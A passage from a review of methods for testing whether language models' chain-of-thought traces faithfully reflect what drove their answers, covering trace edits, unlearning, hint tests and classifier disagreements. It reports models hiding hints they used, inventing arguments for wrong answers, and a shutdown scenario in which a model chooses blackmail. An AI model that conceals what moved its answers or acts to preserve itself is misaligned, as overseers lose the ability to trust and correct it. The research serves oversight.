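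Even with clean data, this criterion is closely tied to answer agreement. In one of Mehta's examples, the correct answer is 72 and five paths give 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72. If the model also gives 72 without reasoning, the only path that counts as faithful is the one with the arithmetic mistake, which gives 62. Whenever the answer without reasoning matches the most common answer, the average score is 1 minus the majority share, so the score falls as agreement rises.

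Sampling more paths could still affect which traces an evaluator uses. A majority vote might select traces that are more faithful than average or less faithful. To test this, Mehta would have had to compare the paths that agreed with the majority to those that didn't, instead of averaging over them all.

### Agreement between the explanations themselves

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) provides the main evidence that explanations which agree more tend to be more faithful. The study tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of commonsense questions, and obtained several explanations for each question by either paraphrasing it or resampling the same prompt. The models' stated confidence in their explanations was not a useful alternative to measuring agreement,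 because it was nearly always high.

For chains of thought, Tanneru and colleagues used an entailment model to match steps between the two traces, then measured agreement as the fraction of steps across both traces that had a match. Like Sun and colleagues' content score, this measure ignores the order of the steps.

The study also examined a simpler kind of explanation, in which the model rates how important each word of the question was. In one example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the model must say how many Steven has. The listed importance scores are 60% for "peaches" and 20% each for "Jake" and "Steven". The numbers 11 and 17 get nothing, although the answer, 28, is their sum.

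Tanneru and colleagues tested the faithfulness of these lists by replacing the important words with synonyms and checking whether the new list contained the synonyms in the expected order. This is also a test of consistency, and they scored it with the same formula for comparing ranked words. A model that habitually rates the main noun highest would produce stable lists and pass the faithfulness test even if the noun didn't affect its answer. The positive correlation for word lists is therefore weak evidence. This objection doesn't apply to their results for chains of thought, but the models they tested are old and wrote much simpler explanations than current reasoning models do.

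In *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, Da, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure agreement in more detail. They have the model list the sub-questions it needs to answer, answer each one, and connect the results in a graph. They compare graphs from repeated samples by how much editing it takes to turn one into another. This allows for branching arguments, which a comparison of step order handles badly. But the model builds the graph on request, so the traces it would ordinarily write may not agree even when the graphs do.

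*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) describes cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, usually with highly similar step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was significantly less similar when its answer changed, by 0.132 on the similarity scale. If such similar reasoning can precede opposite answers, agreement between traces is poor evidence that the reasoning determined the answer. However, a small difference in the reasoning can be decisive and still barely affect the similarity score.

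### Better criteria and missing tests

The direction of these results closely matches what each criterion favours. The criteria used by Mehta and by Bolla and colleagues reward changed answers, so consistent answers look less faithful. Liu, Zhang and Lei's measure favours confident answers, and the test that Tanneru and colleagues used for word lists favours stable explanations. An evaluator therefore can't yet say whether agreement and faithfulness are positively related, negatively related or unrelated.

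Criteria based on changes in the answer can fail even without random variation. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared human labels of faithfulness with a score that measures how much the probability of the answer changes when steps are removed from the trace. The score's AUROC was 0.349, so it usually rated unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the missing steps again, while an argument constructed to fit an answer is more fragile. Alternatively, the labels may be wrong, since human readers may be judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

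They also found that 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had incorrect answers. Consistent answers are more often correct, so in future studies agreement could appear to detect unfaithfulness when it only detects mistakes. Researchers should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect answers.

Sampling both the original and the edited version many times would solve the problem of random variation. Suppose the pharmacist's model picks B in 16 of 20 runs with the original question and in 10 of 20 after she deletes the kidney results. The estimated effect is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 58. This estimate is imprecise, but unlike a single changed answer, it accounts for the model's ordinary variability. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses a related method, resampling from different points in a trace to find where a hint that the model never mentions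 shifts the distribution of answers.

Shukla and colleagues plan another safeguard. Before editing a step in the trace, they will record how the answer should change, and they will count only changes in that direction. If an edit increases a calculated dose, for example, a lower final dose would not count. They will combine these tests with answer and trace agreement into one score, then compare it with experts' judgments of whether the reasoning is a valid derivation. A good result would show that the score detects bad mathematics, which is useful but different from detecting unfaithfulness.

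Existing comparisons of detection methods do not fill the gap either. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) evaluates eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces, including editing the trace, examining token probabilities and asking a language model to judge. None of them scores agreement between repeated samples.

The studies also cover only medical exam questions, mathematics problems, and short factual or commonsense questions, all of which have brief answers that are easy to compare. None tests agreement on long agentic tasks or open-ended advice, where an evaluator might be most tempted to rely on it. The models that Mehta describes as frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, appear only in Mehta's study, which has the least reliable data.

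## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

Repeated sampling may never produce a trace that would have led to a different answer, so it can't show whether the answer depends on the trace. An evaluator has to create such traces by changing what the model wrote. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out four ways to do this, which researchers have adapted or criticized in many later tests.

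### Four ways of changing a trace

Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question at temperature 0.8. The traces averaged four sentences.

Their first test is early answering. They cut each trace off after zero sentences, one, two and so on, and asked for the answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer without the trace, the trace may be post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after settling on the conclusion. If the answer changes as more of the trace is restored, that counts towards faithfulness. The score is the area over a curve that shows how often the answer matches the final one at each cut. If the answers match 40% of the time with no trace, then 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% as each of four sentences is restored, the score is 0.30. A trace that never changes the answer scores 0.

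In the second test, adding mistakes, another model rewrites one sentence to include an error. The original model then continues from the error and answers. One question stated that 30% of an invented people own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. When the edited trace gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of its original answer, 7.2%. A changed answer like this counts as faithful. The score is again an area over the curve:

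| Question set | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. Both tests can mislead. An answer may change because the model handles truncated or unusual text poorly. It may stay the same because the edit contained no real mistake, which Lanham and colleagues estimate could have happened in up to a fifth of cases.

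The third test, paraphrasing, checks whether the wording of the trace encodes hidden, useful information. A model that isn't given the question rewords the beginning of the trace, and the original model continues from there. Accuracy barely changed, which is the result expected from a faithful trace. But a prompt-driven model, which picks B whatever its trace contains, would also pass. So the test is informative only if the answer depends on the trace.

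In the fourth test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, called filler tokens. If accuracy rose, the extra tokens alone would be giving the model room for computation that the trace doesn't show. Accuracy didn't rise, but some newer models do benefit from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a finding by Greenblatt that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked steps.

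The choice of filler also matters. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Fibonacci numbers slightly improved a Qwen model's multiplication, while lists of animals or fruits reduced its accuracy to almost zero. A model may therefore do hidden computation even if dots don't help it. If dots do help, the model still may not compute this way when it writes an ordinary trace.

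### Questions the model can answer anyway

High accuracy partly explains the low scores on easy questions. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so both answers were right on at least 92% of questions. Two right answers always match, so the trace could change at most about 8% of the answers, however the model used it. On AQuA, accuracy was too low to impose any such limit.

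The pharmacist's question about antibiotics may be as easy for a current model as ARC Easy was for the earlier model. If the model can pick B from the question alone, it will still pick B after she deletes the trace, even if it normally works through the kidney argument.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, as a shortcut. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that reasoning often becomes less faithful as models become more capable.

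Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison with three families of open models. Some small models gave matching answers simply because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked again without a trace, and calculated:

normalized unfaithfulness = share of answers that match with and without a trace / share of letters that stay the same after shuffling

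Before this correction, the score was almost unrelated to accuracy (R² = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship), but afterwards R² was 0.74. Bentham and colleagues doubt that more accurate models automatically reason less faithfully, so they caution against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

Their caution is sensible, but the correction probably creates part of the correlation. Suppose each question has four options and the trace never changes any answer. A model that always picks the first letter scores 1/1 = 1. A model that always picks the right answer will choose the same letter only a quarter of the time after the options are shuffled, so it scores 1/0.25 = 4. The accurate model looks four times as unfaithful, even though neither model's answers depend on its trace. The stronger objection to the original measure is the arithmetical limit, which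 needs no correction formula.

### Edits that the model corrects or ignores

An unchanged answer can also mean that the model noticed the edit and repaired it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine open reasoning models, including wrong steps and invented facts. They used only problems that all the models had originally solved, and drew eight continuations after each edit. In most conditions, the models nearly always recovered the right answer in a majority of the eight continuations. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

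A model that reads its trace closely enough to correct a false step would get the same score on the adding-mistakes test as one that ignores the trace. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped the models recover, and paraphrasing tended to remove these expressions and lower accuracy. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing therefore needn't mean that the original wording contained a hidden code.

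Traces also contain redundant information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributed this to the remaining steps being enough to recover the answer.

The effect of an edit also depends on its position in the trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a trace after which the model's answer no longer changes. In traces for competition mathematics problems, corrupting 20% of the numbers before this point left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same corruption after it. In the later part, the model often appeared to recheck its answer, but these passages had little or no influence on the answer.

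*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a similar contrast between individual steps. Corrupting steps classed as performative changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Corrupting neighbouring steps lowered accuracy by 2 points. A single score for a whole trace can therefore hide differences in how much the answer depends on each step.

The most avoidable problem is a trace that ends by stating its answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) used worked solutions from GSM8K that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered it by only 4 points. Most of the model's apparent dependence on late reasoning came from copying the final line.

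Garcia also left the reasoning correct but changed the final line to a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, while one with 32 billion did so in about 1%. The solutions came with the dataset, so these results concern how models read supplied reasoning rather than their own. Lanham and colleagues' adding-mistakes test is less prone to this problem because the model rewrites everything after the error. Garcia recommends three controls for any such test: asking the question with no trace, checking where the trace states its answer, and trying edits at every position.

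### Letting the model write the replacement

A handwritten edit may be unlike anything the model would write, so its effect may reveal little about the model's ordinary reasoning. *Thought Branches* uses resampling to avoid this. The evaluator keeps the trace up to a chosen sentence, has the model write the rest again 100 times, and selects the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning. She then compares the answers:

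importance of sentence i = KL(p(answer | sentence i replaced) ‖ p(answer | sentence i kept))

Suppose the model picks B 90% of the time when the kidney sentence stays and 60% of the time when another reason replaces it. The importance is then 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. The importance would be 0 if the replacement made no difference.

The model may bring up the deleted idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore repeats the resampling until the idea stays out, and calculates a second importance score from traces in which it never returns. This score calls for some caution, because traces that never mention the kidney results again may already have been heading towards a different answer.

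In the main test, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it will soon be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. Some traces included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, with importance scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect, so someone reading the trace for a motive could easily have picked the wrong sentence.

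In the same scenario, inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect. Sentences resampled from the model at the same point in the trace had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. This advantage may not extend to mathematics, where 32% of the resampled insertions had no effect on the surrounding text, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones.

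*Thought Branches* also used resampling to study hints that the trace never mentions. The researchers gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they chose a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the trace's first sentence after it, and had the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

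*Thought Branches* transplanted sentences from traces written with a hint into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences it transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. Since the prompt no longer contained the hint, its influence must have come through the transplanted sentences. The word "Wait" was also 30% rarer in traces written with a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. The paper describes this as nudged reasoning rather than an argument invented for a conclusion already reached.

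The gradual rise is good evidence that the answer depends on the trace, but weaker evidence about the hint's effect, because any trace that ends in a wrong answer probably leads towards it sentence by sentence. Transplanting unhinted traces that happened to reach the same wrong answers would show how much of the pattern is specific to hints.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, and it can only test alternatives that the model is reasonably likely to write. This matters for consistent models, because if the model gives the kidney argument every time, there may be nothing different to compare it with.

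### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Deleting a sentence from the trace doesn't delete the corresponding knowledge from the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the knowledge itself:

1. They ask a question with and without a trace, and keep it only if the two answers match.
2. They split the trace into sentences and retrain a fresh copy of the model for each one, making that sentence's content words less probable.
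3. They check that the sentence has become less likely, that answers to 20 other questions have mostly stayed the same, and that general ability hasn't suffered.
4. They ask each altered model the original question without a trace. If any of them gives a different answer, they count the trace as faithful.

Across four small models and four sets of questions, between 22% and 71% of traces passed the unlearning test. Tutek and colleagues also ran an adding-mistakes test on the same questions, and in 12 of the 16 comparisons, more traces counted as faithful under unlearning. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, 64% did under unlearning and 31% under adding mistakes. The trace hadn't changed the answer on any of these questions, so Lanham and colleagues' shortcut would score them all as completely unfaithful.

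Tutek and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. If the answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the trace may be unfaithful. The figure can also be too high, because retraining sometimes changes answers by accident. For that Llama model, unlearning a step changed about 2% of the answers to other questions. With five steps per trace, about the average, accidents at this rate would make roughly 9% of traces pass. That is far below 64%, although accidents may be more common on the question whose vocabulary the researchers targeted.

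The method suits steps that state general knowledge better than steps that repeat facts from the prompt. It could weaken the model's knowledge that antibiotic A can harm the kidneys, but this patient's kidney results are in the prompt, not in the model's parameters. The method also tests the answer that the model gives without a trace, so a positive result shows that the model relies on knowledge stated in the trace, not that it reads the trace. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the step's measured effect, so they can't replace the test.

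Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervene on the model's internal activity instead of its parameters. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that redescribes the activity in one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They treat each feature as a concept. The model answers the question once directly and once after a trace, and the researchers identify the features active at the answer position both times. They then remove these shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

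Δp = P(answer | original activity) − P(answer | activity without the shared features)

The tests covered five models and four sets of questions. For Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by an average of 0.642 across layers, while removing a similar number or strength of other active features lowered it by only 0.14 to 0.17. The shared features therefore supported the answer much more than the others did. Counting or comparing shared features was a poor guide to the size of this drop. Cases with above-median similarity between the two runs were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median drop.

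However, a large drop doesn't show that the answer depends on the trace. A prompt-driven model could use the same features to compute B from the patient's details in both runs. Removing those features would lower the probability of B even if the trace had no effect on the answer. The results fit this concern. Qwen3-8B had its largest average drop, 0.924, on ARC Easy, where Lanham and colleagues found the least dependence in their model. Its smallest, 0.169, was on GSM8K, where written working ought to be more useful.

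Wang and colleagues also compared their measure with earlier ones, using one Llama model on LogiQA. It correlated at about 0.10 with tests based on Lanham and colleagues' methods and at 0.25 with an unlearning-based test. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tests capture different aspects of faithfulness. But some of the tests may just work badly, and only trying them on traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful could settle this.

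### Editing the trace of a perfectly consistent model

Suppose the pharmacist's model has picked B in all 20 runs, using the kidney argument each time. Resampling has produced no other argument, so she has to edit the traces herself. In each trace, she changes "The kidney results are poor" to "The kidney results are normal", deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. As a control, she repeats this using "Kidney function is reduced", which keeps the original meaning. The model picks B in all 20 control runs.

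Suppose the model switches to A in 17 of the 20 edited runs. The estimated effect is then 85 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 59 to 95. This is strong evidence that the answer depends on the trace's claim about the kidneys, because interrupting and rewording the trace without changing that claim had no such effect. But if the model also picks B when she asks for an answer with no reasoning, it can reach B from the question alone, even though it follows the trace when the two conflict.

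If the model still picks B in all 20 edited runs, she can probably rule out a large effect of this edit, since the chance of seeing no switches would be under 5% if the true switching rate were above about 14%. She can't yet conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the trace, because the prompt still reports poor kidney results and the model may have detected the contradiction. If the continuations include remarks such as "Wait, the results are actually poor", she can ask for the answer immediately after the edited sentence, so that the model can't write a correction first. If the model mentions a drug interaction instead, she should edit that as well.

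She can also vary the kidney results in the prompt and the trace independently:

| Kidney results in the prompt | Kidney results in the trace | Trace-driven model | Prompt-driven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | B | B |
| Poor | Normal | A | B |
| Normal | Poor | B | A |
| Normal | Normal | A | A |

Her original 20 samples all belong in the first row, where the two models agree. The models differ only in the two middle rows, and a real model's behavior may fall somewhere between theirs.

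Even a clear switch to A wouldn't show that the trace disclosed everything that influenced the answer. Something the trace never mentions, like the senior doctor's remark in the earlier case, may have led the model to write the kidney argument. To find out whether such a remark mattered, the pharmacist would have to remove it from the prompt and see whether the model still chose B.

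## Testing whether the trace discloses what moved the answer

Suppose the pharmacist deletes the senior doctor's remark from the prompt and runs it 20 more times. The model picked B every time with the remark, but it picks A in 17 of the 20 runs without it. She now knows that the remark moved the answer, so she can look for it in the original traces. All 20 give the kidney argument, and none mentions the doctor.

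She has carried out a hint test. Researchers usually run one in four steps:

1. Ask a question and record the baseline answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, and ask again.
3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the cue.

The score is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the cue.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

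Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an opinion from an authority. These features swayed the models' answers, but the traces rarely mentioned them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarizes a test by Chen and colleagues of whether two models trained to reason at length before answering mentioned the hints they used. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the unauthorized-access hints, the rates were 41% and 19%. Traces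 that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude to make better use of its traces on hard mathematics and coding problems. The share of traces that mentioned the hint rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one question set and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces. It often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

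A single switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it. Suppose a hint changes the answer on 20% of questions, and random variation moves the answer to the hinted option on another 5%. A model that disclosed every hint it used would score only 80%, because the hint didn't cause a fifth of the switches. With four options, an evaluator can estimate the number of chance switches from how often the answer moves to either of the two options that are neither the baseline answer nor the hinted one.

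Newer models have scored higher. In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open-weight models in early 2026, and their scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in the earlier test, scored 74.8% in this one. The prompts, model version and classifier all differed, so much of the apparent improvement since 2025 may come from the method.

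The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where it had influenced the answer. The hint went unmentioned in 12% of the traces, but in 67% of the final answers shown to the user. A pharmacist who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of the disclosures.

### Cues that arrive through tools

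Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, moved the test closer to how AI agents work. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. A trace counted as disclosing the cue only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. They also calculated how often models followed a cue silently:

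silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers whose traces state the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of their traces state the decision, silent adoption is 0.20.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo seldom followed cues from tools, however, so it rarely adopted them silently. If the pharmacist's model found the senior doctor's preference in a retrieved email, she could expect its trace to disclose this less often than if she had typed the preference herself.

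The study is weaker on the third step of the hint test. Each scenario has two sides, and each side serves equally often as the user's preference. A model that took a side regardless of the cue would therefore match it half the time, and the actual rates were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no side when asked without a cue, which helps, but some answers may still have matched the cue by chance.

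Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in silent adoption between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because silent adoption of cues in the user's message increased, which an evaluator tracking only the gap would have mistaken for progress.

### When every run leaves out the same thing

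An omission that recurs in every run is a systematic error, like the extra 3 kg on the bathroom scale. Reading more traces makes the pharmacist surer of the wrong explanation. After 20 matching traces, she can be 95% confident that the model gives the kidney argument at least 86% of the time, and after 100, at least 97% of the time. Neither percentage measures whether the doctor's remark influenced the answer.

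In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, in 30% of runs. Its explanations cited traits or skills in more than 80% of runs and age in more than 60%, but none of the 200 explanations cited gender.

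To find out how common such repeated omissions are, an evaluator needs many traces for each question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, drew 128 samples per question. They then calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

For each question, n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n.

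The shape of this curve shows whether omissions are random or systematic. Here are two invented models that each mention the hint in 10% of traces overall:

| Traces read per question | Model that mentions the hint 10% of the time on every question | Model that always mentions it on a tenth of questions and never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

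With hints from a professor, the curve for a small Gemma model rose to nearly 0.9 at 16 traces, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in black squares marking the answer, the curves for all three models stayed almost flat. On most questions, nearly all traces omit these hints, so further samples would omit them too. The curve for a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, rose somewhat for every type of hint.

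Even the value of 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks, because a mention rate of only 13% per trace would produce it if every question had the same rate. The automated judge used to detect mentions was also inaccurate. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it by hand, only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that mentioned it. False alarms add up across the 16 traces, so if the judge wrongly flagged 3% of traces, faithful@16 would reach 0.39 with no real mentions.

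Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, also report how disclosure varies from item to item, but they measure it in answers to a follow-up question instead of in traces. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the trace a reason to leave out an obvious entry. For example, one reason to avoid Einstein was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They drew 100 samples for each of 50 lists. The obvious entry appeared in over 99% of ordinary responses, but in 7% to 44% of responses with these plausible reasons inserted, depending on the model.

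They then asked the models why the entry was missing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason 35.3% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 1% on one list to 91% on another. This average is probably too low. There were as many follow-up questions as altered samples, so the average seems to include the 44% of samples in which DeepSeek-R1 had listed the entry after all. Without those, its disclosure rate could be as high as 63%. When the inserted reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, the three models' average disclosure rates were only 1.0% to 17.9%.

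### Mention or reliance

The scores also depend on what counts as a mention, which is why Young's three classifiers gave different totals for the same traces. Totals alone don't reveal whether classifiers made random mistakes or measured different things. A breakdown by type of hint is more informative. It compares the classifier that combined text patterns with a panel of language models against the single judge, Claude Sonnet 4:

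| Hint | Traces | Only the panel accepts | Only the single judge accepts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor suggests the answer | 2,034 | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access | 3,232 | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grading code reveals the answer | 2,829 | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

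Kappa can be low simply because one verdict is very common, and the panel accepted 97.3% of the traces with professor hints. But the uncorrected agreement for these hints was also low, at 56.5%.

The direction of the disagreements is the better evidence. If two classifiers applied the same definition and made random mistakes at similar rates, each would be the more generous one about half the time. For the grading-code hints, the split of 313 to 230 is not far from even. For professor hints it is 883 to 2. McNemar's test turns such a split into a statistic:

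χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts. The statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time if the classifiers were equally lenient. It is 12.7 for the grading-code hints and 877 for the professor hints.

A typical disputed trace mentions the professor's suggestion of B, followed by an analysis whose stated conclusion is also B. The panel accepts this because the trace mentions the professor, but the single judge rejects it because the trace presents the suggestion as incidental. With metadata hints, the single judge sometimes applied a looser standard. For example, it accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" that contained none of the keywords.

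Rerunning either classifier would mostly reproduce its verdicts. The choice of classifier also affects comparisons between models. OLMo-3.1-32B, for example, ranked ninth under the panel and third under the single judge. Across the 12 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Young's figures are not entirely consistent, since the overall rate for the text patterns alone is given as 74.4%, but the breakdown by hint type implies about 82%.

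The pharmacist should record separately whether the trace mentions the remark and whether it presents the remark as a reason for the answer. A mention is enough if she only wants a warning that something may have swayed the model, but not if she wants to put the model's reasons in the patient's file. The line "I also arrive at B", for example, implies that the model reached B independently, even though her test has confirmed that the remark influenced the answer.

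Judges can apply the same clear definition with different strictness. Gema and colleagues gave two judge models the same instructions for identifying a decision to follow the cue. The judges' chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but one judge reported more disclosure than the other for every model tested.

### Whether silence makes a trace unfaithful

Some researchers think hint tests hold explanations to too high a standard. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that a decision can depend on a huge number of factors, that people leave many of them out when they explain themselves, and that there is no reason to expect more from language models. It does predict unfaithful traces when training penalizes a model for revealing its reasoning.

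Zaman and Srivastava develop the objection by distinguishing an unfaithful trace from an incomplete one. A trace turns a computation spread across a large network into a short sequence of sentences, so it has to leave things out. They also tested whether traces that omit the hint still affect the answer. Their method, causal mediation analysis, combines prompts and traces from runs with and without the hint:

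direct effect = P(hinted answer | hinted prompt, original trace) − P(hinted answer | original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original prompt, hinted trace) − P(hinted answer | original prompt, original trace)

The "hinted trace" is one the model wrote after seeing the hint but which doesn't mention it. Suppose B has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and trace. If adding the doctor's remark to the prompt while keeping the original trace raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If using the hinted trace with the original prompt raises it to 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.50.

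With professor hints, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. With metadata hints, which state the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger. So a hint can still influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it, as the gradual effects of hints in *Thought Branches* also suggest.

This is good evidence that the hint test doesn't measure dependence. But it doesn't show that the omission is harmless, because any trace that argues for B will tend to make B more likely, whether or not it includes why the model argued for B.

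The comparison with human explanations is also weaker than it seems. People leave out many minor factors, but the hint test includes only cases where the answer changed after the hint was added. Unless the change happened by chance, a trace that doesn't mention the hint omits something that changed the answer. And when a model invents an argument for a wrong answer, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the trace misleads the reader.

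Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the rising faithful@k curves reflect incomplete traces rather than unfaithful ones, because the missing hint turns up in further samples. They argue that if models were only occasionally faithful by luck, the curves would rise similarly for every type of hint. But a model that mentions metadata in one trace in a thousand would also produce an almost flat curve. More importantly, someone who reads one trace learns nothing from a disclosure in another. Calling a trace that omits the remark "incomplete" is fair as long as nobody then treats it as a full account of why the model chose B.

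### Predicting answers to changed questions

A hint test can only reveal an influence that the evaluator thought to plant. A broader approach changes many features of the question and compares their effects on the answer with the reasons given in the explanations.

Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as a patient's symptoms or a person's wealth, and rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. They collected 50 responses to each version. A concept's causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after the change, and its explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across concepts.

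One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o's results were:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

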